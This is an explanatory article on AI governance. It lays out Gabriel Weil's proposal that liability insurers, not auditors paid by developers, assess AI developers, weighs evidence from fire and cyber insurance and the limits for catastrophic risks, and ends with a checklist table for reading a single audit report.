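Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, wants the job of checking developers to go to someone who loses money by getting it wrong. Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that auditors will gradually become more lenient if developers choose and pay them. Legal protection for certified developers makes this worse, because it gives them a reason to do only what earns the certificate. California dropped such protection from SB 813, but Connecticut is starting a pilot in which certification will help companies in court.

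Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would assess each developer themselves or hire evaluators to do it, and could make cover conditional on fixing problems. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, so the insurer must charge $10 million a year to break even. If its evaluator misses a flaw that doubles the risk, the insurer loses $10 million a year on average, so it has good reason to replace a bad evaluator. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but wouldn't have to judge AI models itself.

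Insurer-backed safety testing has worked before. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories because they had to pay for the fires, and car insurers fund crash-safety ratings today. Insurers can also gain from precautions that their customers would neglect. The Institute for Law & AI explains in a post that making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, which matters more to a company insuring the whole street than to the owner.

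But AI insurers may struggle to set the right price. Cyber insurers lacked good data on how often attacks happened and what they cost, and so did little to make their customers safer, according to another post by the Institute for Law & AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Some insurers don't want to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

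Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and that they can charge more when a developer is hard to assess, which gives developers a reason to be open. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the new data will help insurers a little. But insurers can misjudge risks even with their own money at stake. AIG needed a government rescue in 2008 after promising to cover losses on mortgage securities, though it made those promises through lightly regulated contracts rather than ordinary insurance.

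Weil concedes that the plan doesn't work for the largest disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and the risk barely affects the premium. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, keep public oversight of extreme risks, and possibly make all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them. With those additions, the government would need AI expertise after all. Insurance looks most promising for ordinary harms such as data theft and fraud, where insurers will see enough claims to learn which evaluators are good.

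### Checking a single audit report

Someone reading one audit report can't order an inspection, but can learn a lot from what the auditor wrote down. New laws will make this easier. Audit reports under California's law must state what the auditor didn't assess and any serious gaps in its access. In Illinois, they must disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit staff. For any report, a reader can ask these questions:

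| Question | What a good report says | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What was the scope? | The exact claim, model version and safeguards covered | "The company's AI is safe" |
| When did the work take place? | The dates, and what would make the findings out of date | Only a publication date, or a newer model is now in use |
| What access did the auditor have? | The systems, records and staff it saw, and requests the developer refused | "Full cooperation" with no details |
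| What method did it use? | The tests, number of attempts, scoring and error rates | "Industry best practice" |
| Who paid? | The payer, the terms, and other business with the developer | A fee that depends on the result, or one client that supplies most of the income |
| Who signed? | A named person with skills that match the claim, and any past ties to the developer | A company logo, or an expert in a different field |
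| What did the auditor not examine? | Specific gaps and how they limit the conclusion | No gaps at all |
| Can anyone re-check it? | Who holds the evidence and the model version, for how long, and who may see them | The developer holds everything and can refuse |
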